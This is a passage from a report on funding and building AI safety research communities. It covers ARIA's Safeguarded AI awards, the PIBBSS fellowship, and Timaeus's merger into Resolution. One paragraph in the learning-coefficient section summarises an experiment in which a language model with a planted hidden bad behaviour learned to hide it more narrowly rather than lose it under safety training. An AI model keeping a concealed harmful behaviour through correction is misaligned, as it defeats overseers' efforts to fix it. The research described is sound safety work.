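| Cybersecurity, 2026 | £22m for 10 to 15 months | 8 | £2.75m |

The averages are approximate because most of the sums are what ARIA offered, not what it paid. ARIA's list of recipients confirms that it funded 22 theory projects. But £3.5 million was the most it planned to spend in the first year, when it expected to make only 10 to 16 awards, so it is not the total for all 22. If ARIA kept to that limit, it funded more people than it had expected to, with less money for each.

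The theory awards also varied widely in size. Three went to the University of Oxford, whose *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* lists them as £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000. The smallest might pay for one junior researcher for about a year, while the largest could support a small group.

An average cybersecurity award is about 17 times as large as an average theory award, but it does not pay for 17 times as many people. In its call for proposals, ARIA expected each team to have two to four technical staff and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in every eight-week cycle. Computing could therefore cost about £1.6 million over 15 months, more than half of the average award. The eight projects may employ only 16 to 32 technical staff between them. The size of an award is a poor guide to how many researchers it will support, so an organiser who wants to know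 should ask for staff numbers.

The published figures also do not add up to £59 million after the changes of plan. ARIA moved the £18 million from machine learning to tooling, its new name for the theory, platform and sociotechnical work. That £18 million, the £22 million for cybersecurity, the original tooling calls and the first phase of applications total £66.5 million. ARIA may have spent less than it offered in some of the calls, or the sums may overlap.

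### Who took the money

The 22 theory projects have 25 named leaders, most of them academics. Universities lead 16 of the projects, including one in Pisa and two in Tallinn. Two independent researchers, a company called Hashberg and three small research organisations lead the other six.

Nine of the titles use terms from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine. Dalrymple wanted to use category theory because a world model of a whole country might have to join models of its power grid, hospitals and traffic, each written in a different mathematical language. Eight more projects are mainly about verifying or analysing programs, protocols and neural networks. The rest range from the mathematics of abstraction to Petri nets, diagrams engineers use to describe processes with many simultaneous steps.

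Few of the 25 leaders can be identified as AI safety researchers from before the programme. Vanessa Kosoy is the clearest case, since she had already developed a mathematical theory of AI safety, and her project is called Learning-Theoretic AI Safety. Alessandro Abate of Oxford co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* shortly before he won his award. Two is a minimum, because several others had worked on proving properties of neural networks, which some people would count as safety research. But ARIA clearly brought in many people from outside the field, often with awards smaller than an academic grant.

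ARIA could recruit these researchers cheaply because it asked them to change their work so little. Myers found that scientists demand much more money to move further from their usual topics, and most of these researchers barely moved. Sam Staton's project, for example, applies categorical probability, a way of building statistical models from smaller parts. Because the work is still category theory, a contract can attract category theorists who would never have joined an AI safety fellowship.

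For sociotechnical research, by contrast, ARIA mostly paid an existing community to consider ARIA's questions. Three of the six teams it funded came from organisations already working on AI and society: the Institute for Law & AI, the Meaning Alignment Institute and the AI & Democracy Foundation.

The application teams brought in people with practical problems. In the SAGEflex project, Thomas Morstyn, a power systems engineer, and Jakob Foerster, a machine learning researcher, want to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries in Britain's grid, using many AI agents that make local decisions while working together. Grid operators have not adopted such methods because nobody can guarantee their safety, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. The team is writing safety specifications, a series of test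 problems and software for comparing solutions. HASH, a start-up, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains before choosing where verified AI might help.

### What ARIA's money could and could not buy

ARIA could ask for a common product, whereas a fellowship lets each person choose a topic and the organiser has to hope that the results fit together. ARIA wanted the theory groups to produce one document, about as long as a dissertation, that defined the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Software teams would then turn the definitions into working tools. In April 2026 Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead separate theory projects, published a joint paper on combining proofs that parts of a system are stable. The paper is a small sign that the groups were building on each other's work, although the two share a specialism and might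 have collaborated anyway.

Contracts also reach people whom a three-month fellowship could not. Few fellowships could attract a professor who runs a laboratory, and even fewer could hire a software company. ARIA was willing to pay all the costs of a platform project and to fund more than 80% of a senior academic's time. A director can also arrange for outsiders to check the work. In each eight-week cycle of the cybersecurity projects, teams spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. An independent team then spends a week trying to break into it, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing the next target.

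This arrangement leaves researchers dependent on a plan that someone else can change. It also makes the work sequential. The software teams needed the theory, and the application teams needed the software. A 30-month platform project that began in the second half of 2025 would end at about the same time as the whole programme, in late 2027 or soon after. Other teams would have little time to use the finished tools before their ARIA funding ended.

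None of the awards comes with a permanent post. The longest platform projects last two and a half years and the cybersecurity projects at most 15 months. University staff with secure jobs can return to their usual research, but the people they hired with ARIA's money will need another grant. By September 2026 at least seven of the 22 theory projects had closed, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. One of them was the project of Kosoy, the programme's clearest example of an existing AI safety researcher. The closed projects may have finished as planned.

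Paying researchers to do a piece of work does not make them believe in the agenda either. Among the Oxford recipients, Morstyn described the aim as cleaner and cheaper electricity. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, who lead a project on AI in business processes, welcomed the "space to explore rigorous, formal approaches to AI safety". These are good reasons to take part, but researchers can have them without thinking that gatekeepers will make the most powerful AI systems safe.

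Yoshida's theory project has closed, but she now co-leads Safeguarded AI's business project. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads a theory project and belongs to a sociotechnical team. Both have done more for the programme than a single award required, but ARIA paid for all of that work, so it does not yet count as conversion. Stronger evidence of conversion would be researchers applying elsewhere for funding to continue work on world models and safety certificates, or taking on doctoral students to work on them. Many of the theory leaders already supervise students, which gives them a way to train newcomers that Safeguarded AI never set up.

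## Bringing in researchers from other disciplines: the PIBBSS fellowship

Most of ARIA's theorists could keep doing the kind of mathematics they already did, on parts of a plan Dalrymple had written. PIBBSS asked its recruits to make a bigger change for less money. A biologist or a lawyer would spend three months on a question about AI, usually without having done technical work in the field before, and then decide whether to stay.

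### What other disciplines might offer

The founders of PIBBSS bet that intelligent behaviour follows some of the same principles wherever it occurs. If learning, cooperation and the pursuit of goals work in similar ways in brains, ant colonies and AI systems, then neuroscientists and ecologists already have methods that AI safety lacks. Researchers can also study brains and markets now, whereas nobody can study a superhuman AI system until someone builds one.

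Matthew Lutz, a 2023 fellow, had studied the collective behaviour of army ants and suspected that groups of AI systems might also develop abilities that their members lack. Ammann and Nešić describe experiments in which he looked for things that a collective of language models could do but a single, more powerful model could not. A company that tests its models only one at a time would miss such abilities.

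In its funding request on Manifund, PIBBSS compared its approach with guaranteed safe AI. It hoped to reach similar confidence from the bottom up, through a science of AI good enough to predict a system's behaviour from its training. This is a distant goal for a series of three-month projects, and analogies between fields can fail. One 2023 fellow concluded that computational neuroscience methods do not transfer one-to-one to AI, and that some might be useless for interpretability.

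### From application to symposium

According to PIBBSS, 121 people applied in 2022. The organisers gave about 60 of them a work task, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20. As the fellowship became better known, the organisers raised their standards, so the number passing the first stage stayed the same. For the winter 2026 fellowship, PIBBSS asked for a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, followed by up to three rounds of interviews. Applicants did not need a project in mind, because they would develop one and find a mentor during the interviews.

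Mentors make the final choice of fellows, as Lucas Teixeira, who took over PIBBSS's research side in 2024, explained in a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*. This recreates some of the problem Kidd described at MATS, where newcomers have to fit what established mentors want. PIBBSS partly avoids it by letting a few fellows work without a mentor if the organisers are excited by the idea and have good evidence that the person can work alone. A handful did so in 2023, and Ammann and Nešić thought it went well.

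Mentors also gain more than they would from teaching a beginner, because the fellow knows a discipline they do not. One 2023 mentor received pages of useful mathematical and philosophical ideas every week and needed to give very little guidance. In 2022, ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey, and eight of them said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

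Before the fellowship begins, the fellows learn about AI risk in a reading group, which lasted six weeks in 2022. Most of the 20 fellows that year needed this preparation, since six had almost no knowledge of AI risk and another ten had heard of it but never taken part in technical discussions. They then met for a retreat outside Oxford, which introduced them to information theory, reinforcement learning and the arguments about AI risk. At a second retreat near Prague, a few weeks before the fellowship ended, they presented their work and practised pinpointing where they disagreed.

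The organisers were disappointed by how little the 2022 fellows had written up, so in 2023 they added three project reports, due at the start, middle and end of the summer. In each report, fellows set out a research goal, a plan, an account of how the work might make AI safer, and a pre-mortem, in which they imagined that the project had failed and worked out the most likely reasons. The organisers also added a public symposium, which attracted about 170 visitors. Ammann and Nešić listed only one of the 18 fellows as having submitted no written work. The new deadlines probably helped, but the 2023 fellows also had, on average, about three years' more research experience than the 2022 fellows.

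### The cohorts

| Cohort | Fellows | How the fellowship worked |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 20, with 14 mentors | Mostly remote, with an optional office in Prague; $3,000 a month |
| Summer 2023 | 18, with 11 mentors | Remote at first, then six weeks together in Prague |
| Summer 2024 | 12 listed projects | Three months together in London |
| Summer 2025 | Perhaps 23 | Up to six places reserved for research on cooperation between AI systems |
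| Summer 2026 | About 20 expected | London; $4,000 a month and help with housing |
| Winter 2026–27 | About 20 planned | Cape Town; $3,000 a month, with accommodation, workday meals and a return flight |

The 2025 figure is an estimate. The first three cohorts add up to 50, the number of fellows PIBBSS gave in its funding request. PrincInt reported 73 alumni on its home page before the summer 2026 cohort started, which leaves 23 for 2025 if the count includes only fellows. The "over 73 alumni" in the mid-2026 call therefore probably do not include anyone from that summer.

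Two people ran the 2023 fellowship, together doing the work of about 1.5 full-time staff, with outside help for jobs such as judging applications. In 2024 PIBBSS hired Clem von Stengel to direct the fellowship and moved it to LISA, an AI safety office in London. The fellows liked working among other AI safety researchers but regretted the lack of a closing retreat, which PIBBSS had dropped to save money.

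PIBBSS recruited more fellows from philosophy and the natural sciences than from the social sciences, though it wanted both. The 2022 cohort had about five philosophers, four physicists or complex-systems researchers, four brain scientists and three biologists, but only two economists and one computational social scientist. The organisers admitted they had done poorly at attracting theorists of law, politics and institutions. Most of the 2023 projects were again about natural systems. Ammann and Nešić still believed there were lessons to learn from social systems, but they had made more progress with neuroscientists and evolutionary theorists.

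### Which projects worked

In 2022 the organisers judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress. About eleven fellows worked on agent foundations, complex systems or the nature of minds, and roughly half of their projects gained momentum. Another five tried to use their disciplines to understand the kind of machine learning systems that companies build, and these fellows had the most trouble.

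The organisers thought the difference came from vocabulary. A philosopher who studies decisions already shares most of the necessary concepts with researchers in agent foundations. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain how a neural network learns first has to work out what in the network could correspond to a population or to natural selection, and there is no agreed answer. The few who succeeded on such projects mostly knew some machine learning beforehand.

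Other disciplines were easiest to apply to abstract questions, where the organisers expected the benefit to AI safety to be mostly indirect. This is a problem for the founding idea, and it fits Myers's finding that scientists prefer small changes of research topic to large ones. PIBBSS responded by planning to teach more machine learning and by looking for applicants who already knew some.

By 2024 more of the projects dealt with present-day AI systems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied a common tool for breaking a language model's internal activity into features. Researchers often treated these features as independent, but he found that they tended to occur together in patterns. One mentor described a project from that cohort as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", meaning better than about seven in ten papers on the inner workings of neural networks. That is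 a good result for someone new to the field, though well short of a new approach to AI safety.

PIBBSS reports that six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome in 2024 gave it at least 7 out of 10. Eight of nine said they were likely to mentor again, counting those who chose only "somewhat likely". Mentors know the work better than an outside reviewer would, but they also chose the fellows and helped plan the projects, so they were partly rating their own work.

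### Where three fellows went

**Gabriel Weil** was an assistant professor of law when he joined the 2023 fellowship, where he worked on how courts could make AI companies pay for the risks they create. Ordinary negligence law requires a victim to show that a company was careless, while strict liability makes the company pay for the harm regardless. But even strict liability fails for the worst disasters, because no company or insurer could afford the damages. Weil proposed adding punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, to give companies a reason to prevent disasters too large to insure. He published the proposal in a 2024 paper, which the news site Vox covered. He joined PIBBSS's board the same year and is now also a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. He still teaches law at Touro University, though his subject has changed. He says PIBBSS gave him his start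 in AI safety.

**Agustín Martínez Suñé** joined the 2024 fellowship with a background in computer science. Language models can propose plans but often make mistakes in them, so he combined a language model with automated planning software to give measurable guarantees about what the resulting system would do. According to PIBBSS, the fellowship led directly to a postdoctoral offer, which he took up at Oxford. He also began to set up an AI safety scholarship programme for Argentina. He now works for Safeguarded AI, whose agenda is close to his fellowship project.

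**Yevgeny Liokumovich**, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, works on geometric analysis. As a 2024 fellow he turned to singular learning theory. Watanabe had found a formula for how well a model accounts for its data as the amount of data grows, and Liokumovich worked out some of its smaller terms. His change of subject was smaller than Weil's, because geometry is already central to the theory. His case could matter most for building a community, since a professor can teach a new subject to students. PIBBSS reported that he hoped to supervise doctoral students in AI safety, but this was still a plan at the end of his fellowship, which is weaker evidence than a student having started.

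All three changed direction, but none took up the study of intelligence in nature as a lasting agenda. Weil went into AI governance, Martínez Suñé into guaranteed safe AI and Liokumovich into a theory that Timaeus was already developing. PIBBSS told donors that it wanted to produce leaders of new lines of research rather than speed up agendas that already had leaders. For these fellows, it worked more like a good way into AI safety as a whole. That is valuable, but an organiser who pays for a fellowship to build up one agenda may find that its best graduates leave for another.

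### How much the alumni figures prove

PrincInt describes its 73 alumni as "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". Many fellows worked at universities before they arrived, so a university post afterwards is little evidence of whether they changed field. Daniel Herrmann, a 2022 fellow, is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and says the fellowship still affects how he thinks about his work. Someone like him could have switched to AI safety research or could be a philosopher with a lasting interest in AI, and readers can't tell which from a count of alumni.

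The organisers' reviews came too early to measure retention. LessWrong's *PIBBSS*, a list of posts about the organisation, dates them to December 2022, February 2024 and December 2024. Each appeared within about five months of the end of the fellowship. Ammann and Nešić wrote that the "lasting commitment" of the 2023 fellows had positively surprised them, but less than half a year had passed since that fellowship ended. Early reviews can also make a programme look worse than it was. One project from the 2022 fellowship, on how AI systems might keep learning over a lifetime, led to a conference paper only in 2024.

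The reviews also don't show what fellows would have done without PIBBSS. For 2022, the organisers believed they had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, mainly because many had known little or nothing about AI risk before. Those fellows had a lot to learn, but some applicants to AI safety fellowships are already on their way into the field. PIBBSS claimed less about Aron Vallinder, a 2024 fellow who studied how cooperation develops among language models playing economic games. It described his project as good work in line with what he was already doing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025) presents the project as an example of work the foundation funded and doesn't claim that he changed direction.

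PIBBSS could find out much more with little effort by comparing its 2022 fellows with the 20 or so people who reached the interviews that year but did not become fellows. The two groups had similar interests and had passed the same early tests, and the organisers could look up what they are working on now. If far more of the fellows are in AI safety, the fellowship probably made a difference, although the interviewers may simply have picked the most committed people. If similar shares of both groups are in AI safety, most of the alumni would probably have found another way into the field. Mancuso and Broström made this kind of comparison in Sweden.

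Individual accounts still show that the fellowship can move established academics into AI safety, though not how often it does. Weil's published work on AI risk began at the fellowship, and he and Martínez Suñé both say it helped them change field. Gavin Leech wrote that impressive newcomers to AI safety quite often turn out to have come through PIBBSS. He had donated to it through Manifund and said he had also volunteered on its admissions team.

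A better sign that a community is forming is that alumni go on to train others, which also makes the programme less dependent on the few senior researchers it started with. Jan Kirchner, a neuroscientist who credits PIBBSS with helping him move into alignment, was a mentor in the 2023 fellowship when Nischal Mainali used ideas from neuroscience to study language models. Kirchner now works at Anthropic.

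### Longer support for fewer people

After two summers Ammann "wasn't entirely happy" with PIBBSS's research results, as she wrote in the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS*. Three months was long enough for a newcomer to learn about AI safety and start some research, but not to turn a speculative idea into one that an experiment could test. In their 2022 review, the organisers had suggested a longer programme for people who could already work independently. PIBBSS announced it in October 2023, and the first affiliates started in January 2024.

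An affiliateship initially lasted six months and could be extended to a year or more. PIBBSS expected to take two to six affiliates in the first six months and paid them $5,000 a month, compared with $3,000 for fellows. Affiliates spoke regularly with an adviser, usually every two weeks, wrote quarterly reports and met at quarterly retreats. They had to understand AI risk already, whereas fellows could learn about it after being accepted. PIBBSS also recruited affiliates differently from fellows. Nešić said in 2024 that most affiliates came through personal recommendations and that there were very few open calls. This is a sensible way to fill four or five places, but it favours people the organisers' friends already know.

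An affiliate cost less per month than a fellow. PIBBSS first put the cost of an affiliate at $35,000 for six months and later at $50,000, while a fellow cost about $30,000 for three. An organiser could therefore support one affiliate for six months for less than the price of two fellows. Choosing the affiliate would bring fewer new people into the field but give a better chance of finished work.

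Adam Shai is the affiliate PIBBSS mentions most often. He had spent more than ten years studying how brains produce intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford. As an affiliate he applied computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what an observer must remember of a process's past to predict its future. In April 2024 he and his colleagues reported that the internal activity of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, contains the pattern the theory predicts for an observer's changing beliefs. Until then, the theory had not given AI safety a testable prediction about a real network.

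PIBBSS gave Shai an experienced research engineer, Teixeira, who improved the quality and pace of the experiments. Many senior theorists need this kind of help because they have never had to build machine learning software. Shai went on to found Simplex, a research organisation for this line of work, and to take on trainees at MATS. He came closer than any summer fellow described above to what PIBBSS wanted, which was a new line of research with its own leader. But the result appeared less than four months after the affiliateships began, and Ammann said that Shai's ideas were already fairly mature when he arrived. His success shows that PIBBSS could help with the last steps from theory to experiment. It is much weaker evidence on whether six months is long enough for someone who starts with only a rough idea.

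Fernando Rosas, who had published more than 125 papers on complex systems, became an affiliate by a different route. He had wanted to work on AI but saw only engineers building larger models and poorly informed talk about policy. A PIBBSS retreat in March 2024 changed his mind. For a senior scientist who is interested but cannot find a way in, a few days with the right people may help as much as a summer fellowship.

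Adam Scholl, another commenter on Kidd's post, did not agree that theorists should hurry towards experiments. He doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had relied much on quick feedback from the systems of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would have accepted them. Teixeira replied that it would. He thought Carnot and Shannon must have gained from the industrial technology around them, and that researchers do not need years of philosophy before their first experiment. He also said that affiliates were more likely than fellows to share his tastes, because he and his colleagues supported them directly. For that reason, the fellowship had a separate selection committee and was meant to take bigger risks.

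### The founder leaves

Ammann stepped down as director in June 2024 to join Safeguarded AI. She wrote in the announcement that she had not thought of leaving until Dalrymple encouraged her to apply. He knew PIBBSS well because he had mentored some of its fellows. Few people in a small field can run a research programme, so organisers can expect to lose people to each other, as PIBBSS lost its founder to a larger seeding programme.

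PIBBSS was fairly well prepared for Ammann's departure. Nešić had managed its operations for about two years and Teixeira had joined more than eight months earlier, so the two took over together. PIBBSS also set up its first board, with Ammann as president. Its other members included Weil and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel of Timaeus, who had helped bring Murfet into AI safety. The 2024 fellowship had already begun when Ammann left, and the new team saw it through to the end.

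## Building an organisation around one theory: Timaeus and Resolution

PIBBSS let its fellows choose their own questions, and some of its best graduates went on to work on other people's agendas. Timaeus instead started with a theory and hired people to work on it. In June 2026, less than three years after Timaeus launched, its founders joined a much larger organisation where that theory is one approach among several.

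### What the learning coefficient measures

Training a neural network means adjusting its millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its training data. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of all the parameters. The learning coefficient describes how freely the parameters can change around a low point before the network gets noticeably worse.

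In a network with only two parameters, a and b, a loss of a² + b² forms a bowl, and the settings with a loss below a small limit ε fill a circle of area πε. Dividing ε by 100 divides that area by 100. If b has no effect and the loss is a², the low-loss settings fill a long valley of width 2√ε, and the same change divides its area by only 10. In both cases the area is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the bowl and ½ for the valley, so a lower value means that fewer parameters need precise settings. Classical statistics assumes bowls, but the low-loss settings in a neural network can form valleys that cross or come to a point. Mathematicians call such places singularities, and Watanabe's theory covers them too.

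The theory also predicts which of several solutions a network will settle on. For each solution, add up:

number of training examples × loss + λ × log(number of training examples)

The solution with the lowest total wins. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 50. The simple solution has the lower total with 1,000 examples (169 against 395), but the complicated one does with 10,000 (961 against 1,092). More data can therefore lead a network to solve the same problem in a different way.

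Proponents think this matters for alignment because companies shape a model's behaviour largely through its training data, and two models can pass the same tests using different methods. As UK AISI's *Learning Theory* explains, a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in another setting. In one experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a language model a hidden bad behaviour and tried to train it away, but the model instead learned to show the behaviour in a narrower set of circumstances. Timaeus hoped the learning coefficient could reveal such differences in method and show how deeply safety training changes a model.

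Watanabe's formula describes Bayesian learning, which weighs up all possible settings of a network at once, but in practice companies train a network by starting from one setting and adjusting it step by step to reduce error. In 2023 it was unclear whether the theory's predictions would hold for realistic networks.

### From workshops to an organisation

Hoogland came to the subject through MATS, where he trained under Hubinger. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested there in how AI systems develop during training, then helped organise two conferences that led to the developmental interpretability agenda. Researchers on this agenda use measurements from singular learning theory to study how structure forms inside a network as it learns.

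The founders began planning Timaeus in June 2023. They held a four-day workshop with collaborators at the University of Amsterdam that September, a month before the official launch. A week-long conference in Oxford followed, with academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. Senior researchers then spent two days learning about the agenda's long-term open problems.

Timaeus built on existing research. Murfet already led a research group at the University of Melbourne, and two of the papers in Timaeus's first progress report were mostly or entirely finished before the launch. Hubinger helped lead the first grant and advised the organisation. An organiser without an existing research group and a supportive mentor would probably make slower progress.

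| Date | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 4 | Initial budget of $145,000, nearly all from the $142,000 Manifund grant |
| Early 2024 | 6 | Enough to last until October |
| Mid-2024 | Equivalent of 6.5 full-time | $800,000 raised since October 2023 |
| Early 2025 | 8, soon to be up to 12 | About $2.5 million for 2025 |
| July 2026, as part of Resolution | 40 to 80 planned within two years of the launch | $160 million, including $52 million with conditions |

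For most of its first year, Timaeus was short of money. It paid well below the usual rates in AI safety and lacked senior researchers who could lead projects. In mid-2024, its *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 to fund eight months of work on practical applications. Timaeus received $80,680, or 12% of the request. Grants from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped keep it going.

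### Testing the theory

Timaeus first had to find out whether anyone could measure the learning coefficient in a network of useful size. A landscape with millions of dimensions is too large to map, so researchers start from a trained network and make many small random changes to its parameters, favouring changes that keep the loss low. They then estimate the coefficient from how much the loss rises on average:

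learning coefficient ≈ (number of examples ÷ log(number of examples)) × average rise in loss

Researchers tested the method on deep linear networks, which only multiply and add. These networks have little practical use, but mathematicians can calculate their exact learning coefficients. Timaeus reported in early 2024 that the estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

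The other uncertainty was whether structure forms in phase transitions, abrupt changes like water turning to ice. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues at Melbourne found such transitions in a toy network, and the learning coefficient detected them. Hoogland and colleagues then tracked the coefficient while training a 3-million-parameter language model and a 50,000-parameter network that learned to solve regression problems. They found stages of learning that were hard to see in the loss alone, including some in which the loss barely changed while the coefficient fell substantially. The language model's stages matched patterns in its training text, such as which words tend to follow each other and, later, how to continue a phrase that has appeared before.

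These stages were often gradual, unlike the transitions in the toy network, so the researchers started calling them "developmental stages". Timaeus argued that the same theory applied to both kinds of change. That may be right, but gradual stages are a weaker test of the theory, because many accounts of learning would predict stages of some kind.

Liam Carroll and colleagues provided a more demanding test. They trained networks on regression problems and varied the number of different tasks in the training data. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them, while those trained on many learned a general method. With an intermediate number, networks first learned the general method and later switched to memorising. The formula explains all three outcomes. Memorising gives a lower loss, but its learning coefficient rises with the number of tasks until this outweighs the lower loss. Other researchers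 had already seen networks abandon the general method, so the theory explained a known puzzle rather than predicting it. Even so, measurements of the coefficient fitted the explanation, which is impressive.

George Wang and colleagues made the measurements more specific by varying only one part of the 3-million-parameter language model at a time, or by measuring the loss on only one kind of text. They found that some attention heads, the components that pick out relevant earlier words, had partly specialised in computer code. ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper as a spotlight.

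Timaeus also had to show that its methods could work on much larger models. In mid-2024 it had only limited experience with networks of hundreds of millions of parameters; by early 2025 it was working with billions. The staff had worried that larger models would need an impractical number of random samples, but a few hundred samples from a handful of separate runs often gave consistent results. Consistent results can still be wrong, and nobody can calculate the true coefficient of a large language model to check them. Timaeus acknowledged that it did not yet know whether the methods would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

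### What persuaded the funders

Timaeus's budget for 2025 was about three times the total it had raised by mid-2024. The increase came as the experiments succeeded, so the results probably helped, but the few donors who publicly explained their decisions gave more weight to the team.

Adam Gleave, who leads the research organisation FAR.AI, gave money to Timaeus through Manifund in 2024. He was impressed by how quickly it had assembled a good team and produced research. He also wrote that he did not understand singular learning theory well enough to judge it, and that he was sceptical because other elegant theories of neural networks had explained little. If the theory proved to be a dead end, he expected the team to notice and move on. Gleave disclosed that he was an informal adviser to Timaeus and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office. He knew the team better than most donors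 did but was less independent.

AISI was interested in particular uses, and worked with Timaeus on whether the learning coefficient could distinguish a model that had memorised the answers to a test from one that could solve the problems. They also studied how far a model's parameters can be compressed, which affects how easily a thief could copy them out of a company's computers.

The applications went less well than the basic science. In August 2026, Hoogland reported on the four projects in the Manifund request. Timaeus never published the work on memorised tests, partly because other researchers had taken up some of its main ideas, though some of what remained went into a paper on compression. It did not build its planned detector for hidden behaviours, but someone else independently completed a similar project using a closely related measurement. It dropped a project on jailbreaks, which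 are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The fourth project, on why training favours simple solutions, led to a position paper and later to research on correcting biases in reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training.

Underfunding explains part of this, and researchers often change plans for good reasons. But in early 2025 Timaeus aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months. In June 2026 its founders and their new colleagues wrote in the announcement launching Resolution that no theoretical alignment nonprofit had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale, and they made no exception for Timaeus.

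### Why the founders joined forces with others

Four of the seven people named as Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus: Hoogland, Murfet, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. The other three came from AISI, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Murfet had already given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to lead research at Timaeus.

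Their main scientific reason was that singular learning theory could not solve alignment alone. In their analogy, it might supply the "knobs" for controlling a model's behaviour but not the right settings. A developer could use the theory to work out when to intervene in training, but someone would still have to decide what good behaviour is. Scalable oversight could help with that decision, but its researchers need learning theory to predict which shortcuts a model is likely to learn. The founders had seen these connections while AISI and Timaeus worked together. They thought superintelligence might arrive within a few years, and that separate organisations that exchanged ideas only every six months would have few chances to combine them before then.

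The founders also wanted AI systems to do much of the research. This requires engineers, a great deal of computing and strong security, since AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with an organisation that lacks it. A small nonprofit would struggle to pay for all this. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his team at AISI, which ran the £30 million Alignment Project, had been betting on field building, while Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines". This is a major change for the founders of a research community, because money that might have trained more people will pay for computing.

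The new organisation launched as Sequent. Two weeks later Irving announced a new name, Resolution, because a friend's start-up was already called Sequent. The new name also refers to resolution of singularities, a way of turning a singular shape into one that is easier to analyse. Watanabe built his theory on this technique.

### The $160 million grant

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution has a base of $108 million. A further $52 million depends on successful hiring and how much computing the organisation needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to outside alignment researchers and for services that the wider research community shares. Coefficient Giving is initially the only funder.

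The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving already knew Timaeus's work because it had funded it, but six weeks is a short time to settle a scientific dispute about singular learning theory. The grant is therefore better evidence of confidence in the founders, and in AI-assisted theory as a whole, than of confidence in singular learning theory itself. Resolution did not give a breakdown by research area when it announced the grant, so the full $160 million cannot be counted as funding for the agenda that Timaeus began.

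The condition on hiring gives Resolution a reason to grow fast. At launch, it wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. But *Operations Staff*, a later job advertisement from the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, gives a target of more than 60 in six months. Resolution needs experienced researchers, and few people have experience in singular learning theory. Unless it trains more people in the theory, most new staff will probably work on something else.

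### Success or absorption

Irving listed six initial research areas in the interview with 80,000 Hours: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Personas are groups of character traits that tend to appear together in a model. Learning theory at Resolution includes singular learning theory, other theories of deep learning, and computational mechanics, which Shai applied to neural networks at PIBBSS.

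Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he and four other researchers would join Resolution to develop new theory for understanding minds. They do not want their joining to be taken as an endorsement of all of Resolution's other work. Gillen was also unsure how much AI would speed up their research, even though automation is one of the main reasons for having a large organisation. If other teams share these doubts, Resolution may end up as several separate agendas with a common funder, without the exchange of ideas its founders wanted.

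The merger can reasonably be seen as a success for singular learning theory. Its leading researchers helped to found the best-funded organisation in alignment theory, whereas Timaeus was still advertising research jobs on hourly contracts in January 2026. Resolution's research directors will also have substantial freedom to choose projects and staff. Irving guesses that a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight will eventually work. Smaller areas should have some protection, because he also argued against putting all the money into one approach, even if time became very short. His reason was that each extra dollar of computing for a single area tends to achieve less than the one before.

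But the agenda no longer has an organisation of its own. Timaeus had always expected to broaden its research, but while it was independent, its reputation depended largely on this theory. Resolution can succeed even if the theory fails, which makes it a safer investment for a donor but also makes the theory easier to drop. The research directors report to Irving, who prefers "shallower" mathematics because it offers quicker progress. He did not say this about singular learning theory, but the theory relies on algebraic geometry, a demanding branch of mathematics. His preference seems likely to favour the theory's measuring tools, while Murfet's more ambitious theoretical work may be harder to defend.

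Outside comment on the merger does little to settle whether the theory deserves more support. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 461*, welcomed the range of approaches and the founders' independence from AI companies, but he did not assess singular learning theory. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose methods Resolution hopes to improve on. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published a criticism of the theory itself, and Timaeus pointed readers to it in its first progress report. One open problem is that a low learning coefficient shows only that a solution is simple for a particular network. Developers cannot use it to tell whether that solution is harmful.

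The merger has been good for the people Timaeus brought together, but it is too early to call it a success for the agenda. Timaeus trained newcomers through MATS and two similar programmes, and it released free software and tutorials for measuring the learning coefficient. Resolution has no general plan to train beginners, although Gillen's team hopes to take on interns later. Some people elsewhere have taken up the ideas. EleutherAI, a group that studies openly available models, decided to examine how networks develop during training, and Gleave gave Timaeus some credit for that decision. Liokumovich turned to the theory during his PIBBSS fellowship. A good test in a few years will be how many people publish on singular learning theory without having worked for Timaeus or with Murfet.

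## Recruiting and training the first researchers

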